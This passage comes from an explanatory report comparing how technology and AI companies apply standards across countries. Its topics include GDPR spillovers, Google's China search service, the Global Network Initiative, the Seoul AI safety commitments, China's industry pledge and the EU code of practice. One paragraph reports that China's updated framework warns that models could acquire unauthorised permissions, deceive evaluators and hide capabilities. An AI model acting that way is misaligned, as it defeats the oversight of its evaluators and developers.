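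A stronger test would compare the change in value of companies that switched from local standards to a global one with that of similar companies that did not switch. Even then, the companies that switched would probably be those that expected to gain from it. A company with dozens of old plants in countries with weak laws might have to spend much more to meet a global standard, and its shareholders could lose money even if the switch had been profitable for others.

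## Internet companies under European privacy law and Chinese censorship

Internet companies have also had to decide whether to apply one country's strict rules abroad. The European Union's 2018 privacy law required more than most of their own policies, and they could give users elsewhere the same protection. Google had earlier faced a harder problem in China, where the law required it to hide search results it showed in other countries.

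### What Microsoft and Facebook did in 2018

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, gives people rights over the data that companies hold about them. Regulators can fine a company that breaks it up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) explains that the law covers companies established in the EU, and companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. A Brazilian in São Paulo who signs up with an American company is therefore usually not covered by the GDPR, unless the contract is with the company's European subsidiary.

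Four days before the GDPR took effect, Microsoft (2018) promised to extend the law's core rights to all its consumer customers worldwide. These customers could use an online "privacy dashboard" to find out what data the company collected about them, correct it, delete it or take it to another service. Business customers got compliance tools and contractual commitments instead. The announcement did not mention other parts of the GDPR, such as its rules on consent, and it did not offer customers outside Europe a European regulator to complain to.

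People used rights that their own law had not given them. In September, Microsoft (2018) reported that about 2 million people in the United States had used the dashboard since May, more than in any other country. The figure doesn't show how many corrected or deleted anything.

All Facebook users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with its Irish subsidiary, so the GDPR would have protected almost 1.9 billion people. According to *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach*, a Reuters report in The Irish Times, the company confirmed in April 2018 that from May only Europeans would keep their Irish terms. It would move about 1.5 billion people in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to terms with its American parent company.

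Facebook said it applied the same privacy protections everywhere. It said it made the move because EU law required specific language in privacy notices, including legal terms that do not exist in US law. In *Complying With New Privacy Laws and Offering New Privacy Protections to Everyone*, Facebook executives Egan and Beringer (2018) promised users everywhere the same tools for seeing, downloading and deleting their data. They also said Facebook would ask everyone, starting with people in the EU, whether it could use data from other websites and apps to choose their advertisements.

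But offering users a privacy setting does not give them a legal right. Associated Press' *Microsoft pledges to extend EU data rights worldwide* (2018) contrasted Microsoft's pledge with the position of Facebook, which had stopped short of promising European-style rights around the globe. The 1.5 billion users could no longer complain to Ireland's data protection regulator or sue in Irish courts. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, told Reuters that Facebook would also have more leeway with data such as browsing history, which US law protects less.

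### Why one law produced two responses

The cost of building the tools doesn't explain the difference. Microsoft had more than 1,600 engineers working on GDPR projects, and Facebook had hundreds of employees preparing for the law. Once a company has built a download button for Germany, it can offer it in Brazil at very little extra cost, and both companies did.

Facebook's and Microsoft's business models better explain their different responses to the GDPR. Facebook sold advertising, which it could target better with data from other websites and apps, so strict consent rules for another 1.5 billion people might have cost it a lot of revenue. Microsoft sold software and cloud services to companies that had to comply with the GDPR themselves. In the post announcing its worldwide promise, Microsoft also told those companies that most of them would find it cheaper and more efficient to keep their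 data in its cloud. Microsoft had supported a national privacy law in the United States since 2005, and it could expect to sell more compliance tools if one passed.

Legal exposure probably mattered most to Facebook. Moving 1.5 billion users out of the law's reach meant that their treatment could no longer lead to a fine, though the maximum fine remained 4 percent of worldwide revenue. The company had particular reason to worry in April 2018, a month after it disclosed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had wrongly obtained the data of millions of users. Microsoft's promise carried much less risk because it gave customers outside Europe no new way to bring a case under European law.

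The companies' responses also differed less than they first appear to. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, moved its non-European users from an Irish to an American contract on 8 May, two weeks before Microsoft made its worldwide promise. LinkedIn said that it had "simply streamlined the contract location" and that all users had the same privacy protections. Microsoft and LinkedIn together therefore offered European-style rights worldwide while reducing the number of people who could enforce them in Europe. An AI developer could similarly promise the same testing everywhere but leave people in most countries with no one who could enforce the promise.

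### What changed for users outside the EU

Few companies followed Microsoft's example, at least in writing. Frankenreiter, in *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law*, tracked almost 700 privacy policies for two years from November 2017. Most US online services gave European consumers more protection than American consumers. Google and Facebook had introduced new policies worldwide, but Frankenreiter called them "outliers, not the norm" in a summary for ProMarket.

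A privacy policy is only a company's description of its conduct, so studies of what websites do are better evidence. Most of these studies count trackers, the code that advertising, analytics and social media companies use to record what people do online. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Websites substantially reduced their contact with outside technology providers, including sites that the law did not bind.

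*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) found less evidence that the law's effects spread outside the EU. Its main analysis estimated that the GDPR removed about 3.9 trackers per publisher. If publishers outside the EU had also cut their trackers because of the law, a comparison with them would have understated its effect. A stricter comparison, between Europeans visiting EU sites and Americans visiting non-EU sites, should then have shown a larger effect, but the estimate was 2.9. The two studies may still be compatible, because Peukert and colleagues looked at technology providers in general and found especially pronounced changes among less popular sites.

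In January 2025, popular websites still connected visitors to more trackers outside the EU than inside it. Yu and colleagues opened the same sites from ten countries. Across the 420 sites that loaded everywhere, they found an average of 4.8 tracker connections per site from Germany and Spain, and 9.7 from the eight countries outside the EU. Cookie banners, which tell visitors about data collection or ask for their consent, appeared in all ten countries on 119 sites (28 percent), only in Germany and Spain on 68, and in none on 97. Yu and colleagues see a moderate Brussels effect in the banners, but conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" for people inside the EU.

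A banner that looks the same in two countries can also limit tracking less in one of them. In a sample of 36 sites, visitors in Germany who ignored the banner encountered 48.5 percent fewer trackers than those who accepted. In California the reduction was 21.1 percent, because the law there lets sites track people until they object.

In *RegTrack*, Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026) visited 743 popular sites from eight places to measure the difference consent makes. The table gives the average number of advertising and tracking domains that a site with a consent banner contacted.

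| | France | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor does not respond to the banner | 9.3 | 48.5 |
| Visitor accepts everything | 33.9 | 56.2 |

The French visitor has about 80 percent fewer trackers before clicking "accept", but loses much of that advantage after clicking it. Prasad and colleagues cite user research in which 72 percent of people accept. If the same share accepted in both places, users would average 27 trackers in France, still half the 54 in Ohio.

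These comparisons cannot prove that the GDPR causes the difference, since advertisers might also pay more to reach Americans. Brazil is a useful check because its privacy law closely follows the GDPR, but its regulator has done little to enforce the rules on consent. Popular sites showed banners to Brazilian visitors about as rarely as to visitors from the other non-EU countries. European authorities, by contrast, had issued 833 fines totaling about €3 billion for processing data without a sufficient legal basis. Website operators seem to respond to enforcement more than to the text of a law.

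There is less evidence about apps. *Exploring Hidden Geographic Disparities in Android Apps* (2025) examined 10,685 apps that were each available in only one of seven locations. Privacy policies differed by location, and apps exclusive to Tokyo requested more than the global average number of permissions that Android classes as dangerous. But the study compared different apps made for different markets, so it doesn't show whether any company treated its own users unequally or whether the GDPR contributed to the differences.

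Web tracking has turned out to be easy to vary by country, although Bradford thought that companies often find data privacy technically hard to divide that way. A website can check where a visitor is and load the trackers that local rules allow. In almost a quarter of their visits to the 420 sites, Yu and colleagues saw a connection to a location service run by OneTrust, which sells consent software. Companies offered tools worldwide when they were cheap to share, such as Microsoft's dashboard, but many kept tracking by default where it made money and was legal.

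### Google's censored search service

Companies could extend European privacy rights to Brazil without anyone's permission. Google did not have the same freedom in China, where search companies with a local presence had to remove links to content the government considered illegal.

Google had run a Chinese-language search service from servers abroad since 2000. In *Testimony of Google Inc*, Schrage (2006) told the US Congress that Chinese internet providers filtered this service so heavily that it was slow, and unavailable about 10 percent of the time. Google's local competitor Baidu had grown from 2.5 percent of the search market in 2003 to 46 percent in 2005, while Google had fallen below 30 percent. To fix the service, Google needed servers in China, and running them required a licence that obliged it to censor.

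Google launched its censored site, Google.cn, in January 2006. Schrage admitted that the company wanted to be in a huge market where its main competitors already were, but he argued that Chinese users would get more information overall. Google estimated that fewer than 2 percent of searches would lead to pages with missing results. That is a poor measure of what people lost, because the missing results concerned politically sensitive subjects, and faster access to other information did not help people searching for those subjects.

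Google also limited its compliance with Chinese censorship. It displayed a notice when it had removed results, as it did in other countries whose laws restricted content. It did not host email or blogging services in China, because the government could demand data stored there. It also kept the unfiltered Chinese-language version of Google.com online alongside the censored site.

The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ urges Internet companies to put principles before profits in China* (2006) argued that Internet companies should use their superior technology and market dominance to resist demands for censorship. That may have overestimated Google's position in China, where Google was losing the market to Baidu.

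The arrangement lasted four years. On 12 January 2010, Google's *A new approach to China* disclosed that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. They appeared to have got into only two accounts, where they saw account details and subject lines but not the text of the emails. Other people had also gained access to dozens of activists' accounts, most likely through phishing or malware on the users' computers. Google had kept its email servers out of China, which made it harder for the government to demand users' data but could not prevent attackers from stealing it.

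Google announced that it would no longer censor Google.cn, citing the attacks, the surveillance and China's growing restrictions on speech. Talks with the government produced no compromise. In March, Google described self-censorship as "a non-negotiable legal requirement" and began redirecting mainland users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. It kept its research staff and some sales staff in China. Officials then threatened to revoke its licence, and in June Google replaced the automatic redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site, according to Index on Censorship's *Google adopt "new approach" in Chinese censorship battle* (2010).

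### Withholding a promise and being barred from keeping it

Microsoft did more than the law required, while Facebook withheld a protection it could have given. Like the developer in a country with no law on testing, Facebook faced no legal conflict and could have left Brazilians and Australians on Irish terms. The difference in law therefore doesn't justify its choice.

Chinese law barred Google from showing some results on Google.cn, but the conflict was narrower than a general statement about the law would suggest. Google could still tell users that results were missing and store their email outside China. It could also have stayed out of China, as it had until 2006, or left earlier than it did. The law prevented Google from keeping its promise only on a site it had chosen to open, though without that site it would have had a slower service and a shrinking share of the market.

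A company in Google's position therefore has to explain why it entered or stayed in a country and show that it gave up no more than the law required. If nobody asks about the second, the company can use a conflict over one kind of search result as an excuse to drop notices and privacy protections too. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate such conflicts, because they look better if the law forced them to drop a protection than if they chose to.

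### What the Global Network Initiative asks of its members

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were the founding companies of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which brings technology companies together with human rights groups, investors and academics. Global Network Initiative's *Core Commitments* (2008) describes the three documents on which the GNI is based. Members agree to protect free expression and privacy wherever they operate. They cannot promise the same result in every country, so they promise to follow the same procedure when local law conflicts with these rights.

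Suppose the police in a country with harsh speech laws ask an email provider for the messages of everyone who has written to an opposition newspaper. Under the Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines*, the provider should insist that the police follow their own country's legal process. It should ask for a written demand that gives the legal basis and the name, title and signature of the responsible official. It should interpret the demand narrowly, for instance by handing over only data about users inside that country.

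If the demand still looks too broad or unlawful, the provider can ask officials to change it, seek help from human rights bodies or other authorities, or go to court. It may choose which cases to fight based on how serious they are, what a challenge would cost and how likely it is to win. The guidelines also tell members to protect the safety and liberty of their staff, which limits what a company can refuse in a country where the police might arrest its local employees.

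How a provider can respond to a police request depends largely on decisions it made earlier. Members should assess the risks of collecting and storing personal data in each country and find ways to reduce them. Google's decision about email in China shows one way to act on such an assessment, though the guidelines do not tell members to keep data out of particular countries. Members should also assess the effects on human rights before they enter or leave a country where free expression and privacy have little protection.

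The guidelines' disclosure rules are stronger for censorship than for surveillance. When a member removes content because of a government demand, it should promptly tell users, giving the reason and the authority responsible. For demands about personal data, it need only explain clearly what data it collects and how it responds to such demands, and need not notify the person whose messages it handed over.

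GNI also bars its members from entering voluntary agreements that require them to limit free expression or privacy in ways that conflict with its principles. Members have three years after joining to revoke any such agreements they have already made. This rule prevents governments from using agreements to obtain restrictions that they have not put into law. AI developers could use a similar rule if different governments asked them to sign different national pledges.

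The rest of the procedure would also carry over fairly easily. If a government ordered a developer to keep secret part of a safety evaluation it had promised to publish, the developer could ask for the order in writing, publish the rest, and say that it had left something out and under which law.

### Who checks, and what outsiders can learn

Independent assessors examine each member every two years. They review its internal policies and a selection of cases in which it responded to governments. GNI's board then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and improving over time. The first round covered the three founding companies. Foley Hoag, a law firm that was one of the three assessors, describes that round in *Assessing corporate policies and procedures to protect freedom of expression*.

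The assessments are confidential. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) publishes a report on each round, with anonymous examples, and members tell the public the outcome of their own assessment. *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* defends this as a way to verify what companies do while the detailed reports go only to GNI's board. Confidentiality probably helps assessors see more, since a company has little reason to show them a secret police demand if the government will read about it later. But a user in a particular country cannot tell from the anonymous examples whether her own email provider resisted a demand or complied at once.

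The standard is also lenient. A company can show good faith and improvement while handing over a lot of data, just as chemical companies could pass an audit of their management systems without meeting any limit on emissions. GNI could reasonably reply that requiring a fixed result would be unfair, because a member in a country with independent courts can win cases that a member elsewhere cannot. But an assessor could compare members that face similar demands in the same country. Publishing the results without naming the demands would give outsiders much more information.

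GNI's members also face the older objection that they should not operate in such countries at all. GNI leaves that decision to each company, arguing that the risks depend on the service as well as the country and that leaving can hurt users too. Distinguishing between services is sensible, because a search engine that hides some results does less damage than an email service that exposes its users. But each company may earn a lot of money by staying, and GNI concedes that even principled conduct and joint pressure may not improve what governments do.

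GNI cites a 2019 ranking by Ranking Digital Rights as evidence that its members behave better than other companies. The GNI members it covered earned the highest scores, which reflected "relatively strong governance and oversight of human rights", as GNI requires. The scores don't show how many demands the companies refused or whether joining GNI changed how they responded, and the records researchers could use to find out are mostly confidential.

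## The Seoul commitments and China's own industry pledge

In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. That December, seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate domestic pledge. The signatories of the two pledges develop similar technology, and three Chinese companies eventually signed both.

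### What the companies promised in Seoul

Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. South Korea had two (Naver and Samsung), as did the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, also signed. In February 2025, MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had joined, which brought the total to twenty.

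Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to assess a model's severe risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which such a risk becomes intolerable, explain how they chose them and give examples. For each threshold, they agreed to say in advance which safeguards should keep the risk below it and what they will do if a model reaches it. The full text is available from AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents.

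Suppose a developer decides that none of its models should be able to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. If tests show that a new model comes close, the developer adds safeguards, such as a filter on chemistry questions, and tests again. If nothing it tries reduces the risk enough, it has promised not to release the model or continue developing it.

The signatories were to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to use outside experts for testing, protect unreleased model weights, reward people who report flaws, and help users recognise AI-generated images and sound.

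### How a uniform text allows for differences

The Seoul commitments do not distinguish between users in different countries. A company that followed them could not release a model in Jakarta with risks it had judged intolerable in Chicago. But the text leaves many decisions to each company and its home government.

The companies' thresholds differ most. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades nine developers. Google DeepMind's framework also refers to severe harm but gives no figure. OpenAI and Google are both headquartered in California, so national law cannot explain the difference.

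The commitments give home governments a special role in disclosure as well as in setting thresholds. Companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share the details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate. If Z.ai found that one of its models could help attackers shut down power grids, it might therefore tell officials in Beijing. It would have no clear duty to tell the government of another country whose grid was at risk, because the text names no government other than the company's own.

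### The Chinese pledge compared with Seoul

The Chinese pledge came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The first signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's Volcano Engine. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese companies on the Seoul list, also signed the Chinese pledge. The table compares the Seoul text with the English version of the pledge in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

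| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Only general-purpose models at the frontier | AI models in general, with extra attention to large ones |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and enough resources | Appoint a safety leader and a specialist team |
| Risk limits | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
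| If safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | Do not develop or deploy the model | No equivalent promise |
| Testing | Test for severe and novel threats, inside and outside the company | Test before each release or update, including for reliability in fields such as medicine and finance |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025 | Safety measures, model limits and potential risks, with no deadline |
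| Data | No separate commitment | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and control access to it |
| Security | Protect unreleased weights and guard against insiders | Monitor hardware and software, run penetration tests and prepare for emergencies |
| Open-source models | No separate commitment | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| AI-generated content | Help users recognise it | No equivalent promise |

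The Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge match on risk management, testing before release, transparency and safety research. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found some identical wording and thought the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese pledge.

The main omission from the Chinese text is a promise to stop. Its "baseline" could in principle work like a threshold, but signatories do not have to say what they will do if a model falls short of it. They promise only to set out how they will identify and reduce risks. Singer suggests that after an earlier crackdown on technology companies did lasting damage, the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive.

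The additions in China's pledge suit Chinese companies, many of which release their models' weights for anyone to download. The clause on open-source models covers a risk that the Seoul text hardly addresses. The clauses on data and infrastructure also go further than Seoul. A hospital that uses an AI system to sort patients' records may benefit more from these clauses than from a risk threshold for nerve agents. However, the call for "appropriate" safety measures for open models is very vague.

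The missing promise on AI-generated content matters less because China introduced binding rules on labelling such content in 2025. Comparing pledges clause by clause can therefore make a country's companies look lax about something its law already requires. But the law does not fill the larger gap, because no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses frontier risks, according to the Future of Life Institute.

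### A separate text brought in more Chinese companies

Only one Chinese company signed the Seoul commitments, although the organisers had approached others. Seventeen signed the domestic version seven months later. This fits the argument that looser terms attract more signatories, but the terms may not have been the main reason. A Chinese ministry backed the domestic pledge, and Singer says China tends to launch its own initiative before joining a similar international one. In 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration.

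MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments two months after the Chinese pledge, but Alibaba and DeepSeek had still not done so by June 2026. Those two may have seen the Chinese pledge as a substitute for the Seoul commitments rather than a step towards them.

The pledge could also become law. Working groups from the same alliance drew up recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer says that these helped form the basis of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. While American companies may make a promise to head off a law, a Chinese company that signs a pledge with ministry backing may be learning early what the law will require.

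In July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions, issued a revised version of the 2024 pledge. It added commitments to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings and to cooperate internationally, but it still did not include a promise to stop. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) calls the revision a slight expansion and says that DeepSeek did not take part. The Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek under the revised text but describes it as a signatory of the 2024 pledge, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek signed the revision.

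Government guidance has moved further towards covering the risks discussed in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute takes version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework as a sign that the government plans national standards for frontier risks. In October 2026, Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* reported that China had published an updated framework on 14 September. The updated framework warns that models could acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators and hide their capabilities. The 2024 pledge, by contrast, refers only briefly to "uncontrollable elements" in applications such as AI agents.

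### Who published a framework

The table shows how the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index stood on 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded them on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | Home country | Signed in Seoul | Date of current framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | April 2026 | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | April 2025 | C+ | 2.28 |
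| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | Yes | April 2026 | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | Yes | April 2026 | C− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | Yes | None | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | No | None | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | Yes | August 2025 | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | No | None | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | Yes | None | F | 0.33 |

Of the nine companies, only the five American ones had published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had never promised one, but Z.ai and Mistral had promised one and were more than a year late. Elmgren and colleagues had found in October 2025 that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy everywhere and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them.

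The summit only partly explains why the American companies published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published early versions when they signed. Meta's and xAI's frameworks are better evidence that the deadline had an effect, although investors or the prospect of legislation could also have prompted them.

Publishing a framework is also only the first step. The reviewers found that companies rarely set numerical thresholds. They praised some of xAI's, but found no procedure linking a breach to a release decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". For Google DeepMind, it was unclear who could halt a release without senior executives' agreement, and a company cannot keep the Seoul promise to stop unless someone is responsible for doing so.

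Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, while the institute listed implementation as in progress at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. These findings rest largely on the companies' own accounts. The index covers only two of the nine signatories from outside the United States, too few to show how non-American companies behaved in general. It leaves out Cohere, G42, Naver, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute.

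The best public evidence on the Chinese pledge is a count of published safety-test results by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published results for 31 of the models, only nine of which had results available by launch. Seven of the nine companies, or their subsidiaries, had signed the pledge.

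These figures show that an outsider usually cannot check whether a particular Chinese model went through the promised tests, but they do not show that the companies broke their promise. The companies promised to test their models and to disclose limits and risks, but not to publish test results. Many of the 857 models also came out before the pledge existed. Arab48 explains that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions, so a company that tested one model and released ten variants would score badly. SemiAnalysis warned against reading the figures as a safety ranking.

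There may be other evidence of compliance. A reader's comment under the article by Elmgren and colleagues says that in July 2025 DeepSeek and other companies published accounts of how they had carried out the original pledge. Such accounts could show which teams and procedures a company set up, but they would be self-reported.

### Law, money and business models

Chinese companies have less reason than American ones to write their own frameworks. Chinese law already requires them to register algorithms and assess security before offering certain services to the public, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. Companies also follow many formally voluntary official standards because regulators refer to them when judging compliance with binding rules. The Future of Life Institute suggests this partly explains why Chinese companies make few voluntary commitments. It also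 says the law accounts for much of the credit its reviewers gave Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Chinese law doesn't stop anyone from publishing a safety framework. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published one with the consultancy Concordia AI, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues note that the lab used testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute. If a state-backed lab can publish a framework, Z.ai probably could too.

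European law doesn't explain Mistral's last place in the index either, since the EU has gone further than most governments in regulating AI safety. When AFP asked about the ranking, Mistral replied that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Like the three Chinese companies, Mistral releases models that users can download and modify.

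That may be a better explanation than nationality. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add a filter after release or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, other people can remove the safeguards, and it cannot take the copies back. It therefore has to be much surer of a model before release, and an honest promise to keep risks below a threshold could rule out the product it wants to sell. Mistral and DeepSeek would give up more by making that promise, but publishing weights also makes careful assessment more important. An American company that publishes its most capable models' weights would be a useful comparison, but the leading American companies in the index mostly sell access to models kept on their own servers.

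Money matters too, but it doesn't explain the whole ranking. A small developer may have nobody to spare for months of testing, but Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, scored almost the same as the much smaller Z.ai. The reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, even though it can afford to train frontier models.

How advanced a company's models are may also affect what it thinks it has promised. The Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A signatory that is a few months behind could argue that it has no such model and so has nothing to assess. But its next model might meet that threshold, so it should write a framework before then.

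The American companies differ more from one another than the average American company differs from the average Chinese one. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one point, while Anthropic and xAI are two points apart. The three Chinese companies are within half a point of one another. Scores can also change quickly under much the same national rules. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), xAI scored 1.23 and Zhipu, now Z.ai, 0.62. A year later they had changed places. The institute changed some of its indicators in between, so the exact changes mean little, but xAI's fall is too large to dismiss easily.

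The earlier 2023 White House commitments allow a similar comparison. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies that signed them, almost all American, on 30 indicators, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The scores ranged from 13 to 83 percent. The companies had made identical promises to the same government, so neither the wording nor home regulation explains most of that spread. However, their businesses differed a lot, and some had less reason than others to publish details about frontier models.

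The evidence suggests that regulation in a company's home country affects how it documents its safety work more than how much it does. The index contains too few companies to separate the effects of law, money and open release. A better test would follow the three Chinese companies that signed both texts and compare what each did about the promises found only in the Seoul version with what it did about those that Chinese officials also backed.

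### The promise to stop

The companies that had done most to carry out the Seoul commitments have since retreated from the strictest part. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a red line. Some now consider whether competitors would pause too, which makes a promise to the public depend partly on what other companies do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

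Whether this breaks the Seoul commitments is debatable. The text allows approaches to "evolve" if companies publish their reasons, and a company could present a new pause policy as such a change. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for competition, and a rival's carelessness does not make a company's own model safer.

Companies can reply that stopping alone achieves little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the next week. This argument is reasonable for misuse, where the least careful developer may determine the overall risk, but much weaker for accidents.

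The reviewers think that conditional promises encourage a race to the bottom. Four leading companies have all retreated, as one would expect in a race. They may also have retreated for the simpler reason that their models were nearing the thresholds, so a promise that had required almost nothing of them in 2024 had become hard to keep. In either case, every signatory had agreed to the same wording, and four companies from one country led the retreat.

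Competition with China still affects the promise to stop. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three did so on the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on the same verifiable terms. The Chinese pledge contains no promise to stop, so Chinese companies could keep it in full and an American company waiting for them to match its own promise could still wait indefinitely.

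## The EU code of practice and the White House accord

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. In September 2026, they signed a one-page accord at the White House. Both documents concern the dangers of the companies' most advanced models, so comparing them shows what the same companies would promise to a government that could fine them and to one that preferred to let them regulate themselves.

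### A voluntary route to a legal duty

The code is based on the EU AI Act. Under Article 53, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union must document the model, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category that normally starts at 10²⁵ computing operations used in training. Companies must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. Companies must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older ones into line.

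The Act leaves open how a company should do all this, and the code fills in the details. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the text, which was published on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

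Companies can choose whether to sign the EU code of practice. A company that signs can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the code, and the Commission promises it less paperwork and more legal certainty than if it proved compliance some other way. The Commission can still fine a company that signs the code and then ignores it, because its conduct may breach the Act. The commitment is therefore only partly voluntary. The company chooses to promise particular steps, but the law already requires it to deal with the risks those steps address.

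### From training to release

Suppose a developer trains a model that turns out to be very good at finding flaws in hospital software. If the developer has signed the Safety and Security chapter, it must have a safety framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office. The framework explains how the developer assesses risks, what level of risk it accepts and who in the company is responsible.

The developer then identifies the risks of this model. Every signatory must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. It must also look for others, such as threats to public health. For each risk, it works out how the harm might happen. Here, a criminal gang might use the model to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom.

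Next, the developer tests how much the model would help such a gang, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with limits it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards, such as giving the hacking features only to verified security firms, and assesses the model again. It must not go ahead until it judges the risk acceptable. This rule resembles the Seoul promise to stop, and developers again set their own limits, but the code requires them to explain those limits to a regulator.

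Outside experts must also evaluate the model, unless one of the code's two exceptions applies. The exception for models similar to an existing safe one probably would not apply, because the hacking ability is new. The developer could use the other exception if it had searched early enough for qualified experts and found none.

The developer must also protect the model's weights from theft, including by its own staff. By the time it releases the model, it should normally have sent the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. After the release, it watches for signs that it misjudged the risk and updates the report. The public learns much less than the regulator, because the developer has to publish only summaries of its framework and reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

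### The Commission's powers

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €200 billion could pay up to €6 billion. One with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, which is 15 percent of its turnover.

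Signatories and non-signatories face the same maximum fine, but the Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets the amount. Signing may therefore lower the fine for a company that made an honest mistake.

### Who signed, and why

In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, many of them small European firms. It also listed xAI, which had signed one chapter. The largest developers on the list had all signed by August 2025. The table compares some well-known companies' positions on the code and the White House accord.

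| Company | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | All three chapters | Signed |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | Signed |
| Meta, Nvidia | Not signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | All three chapters | Not signed |
| Mistral | All three chapters | Not signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Not signed | Not signed |

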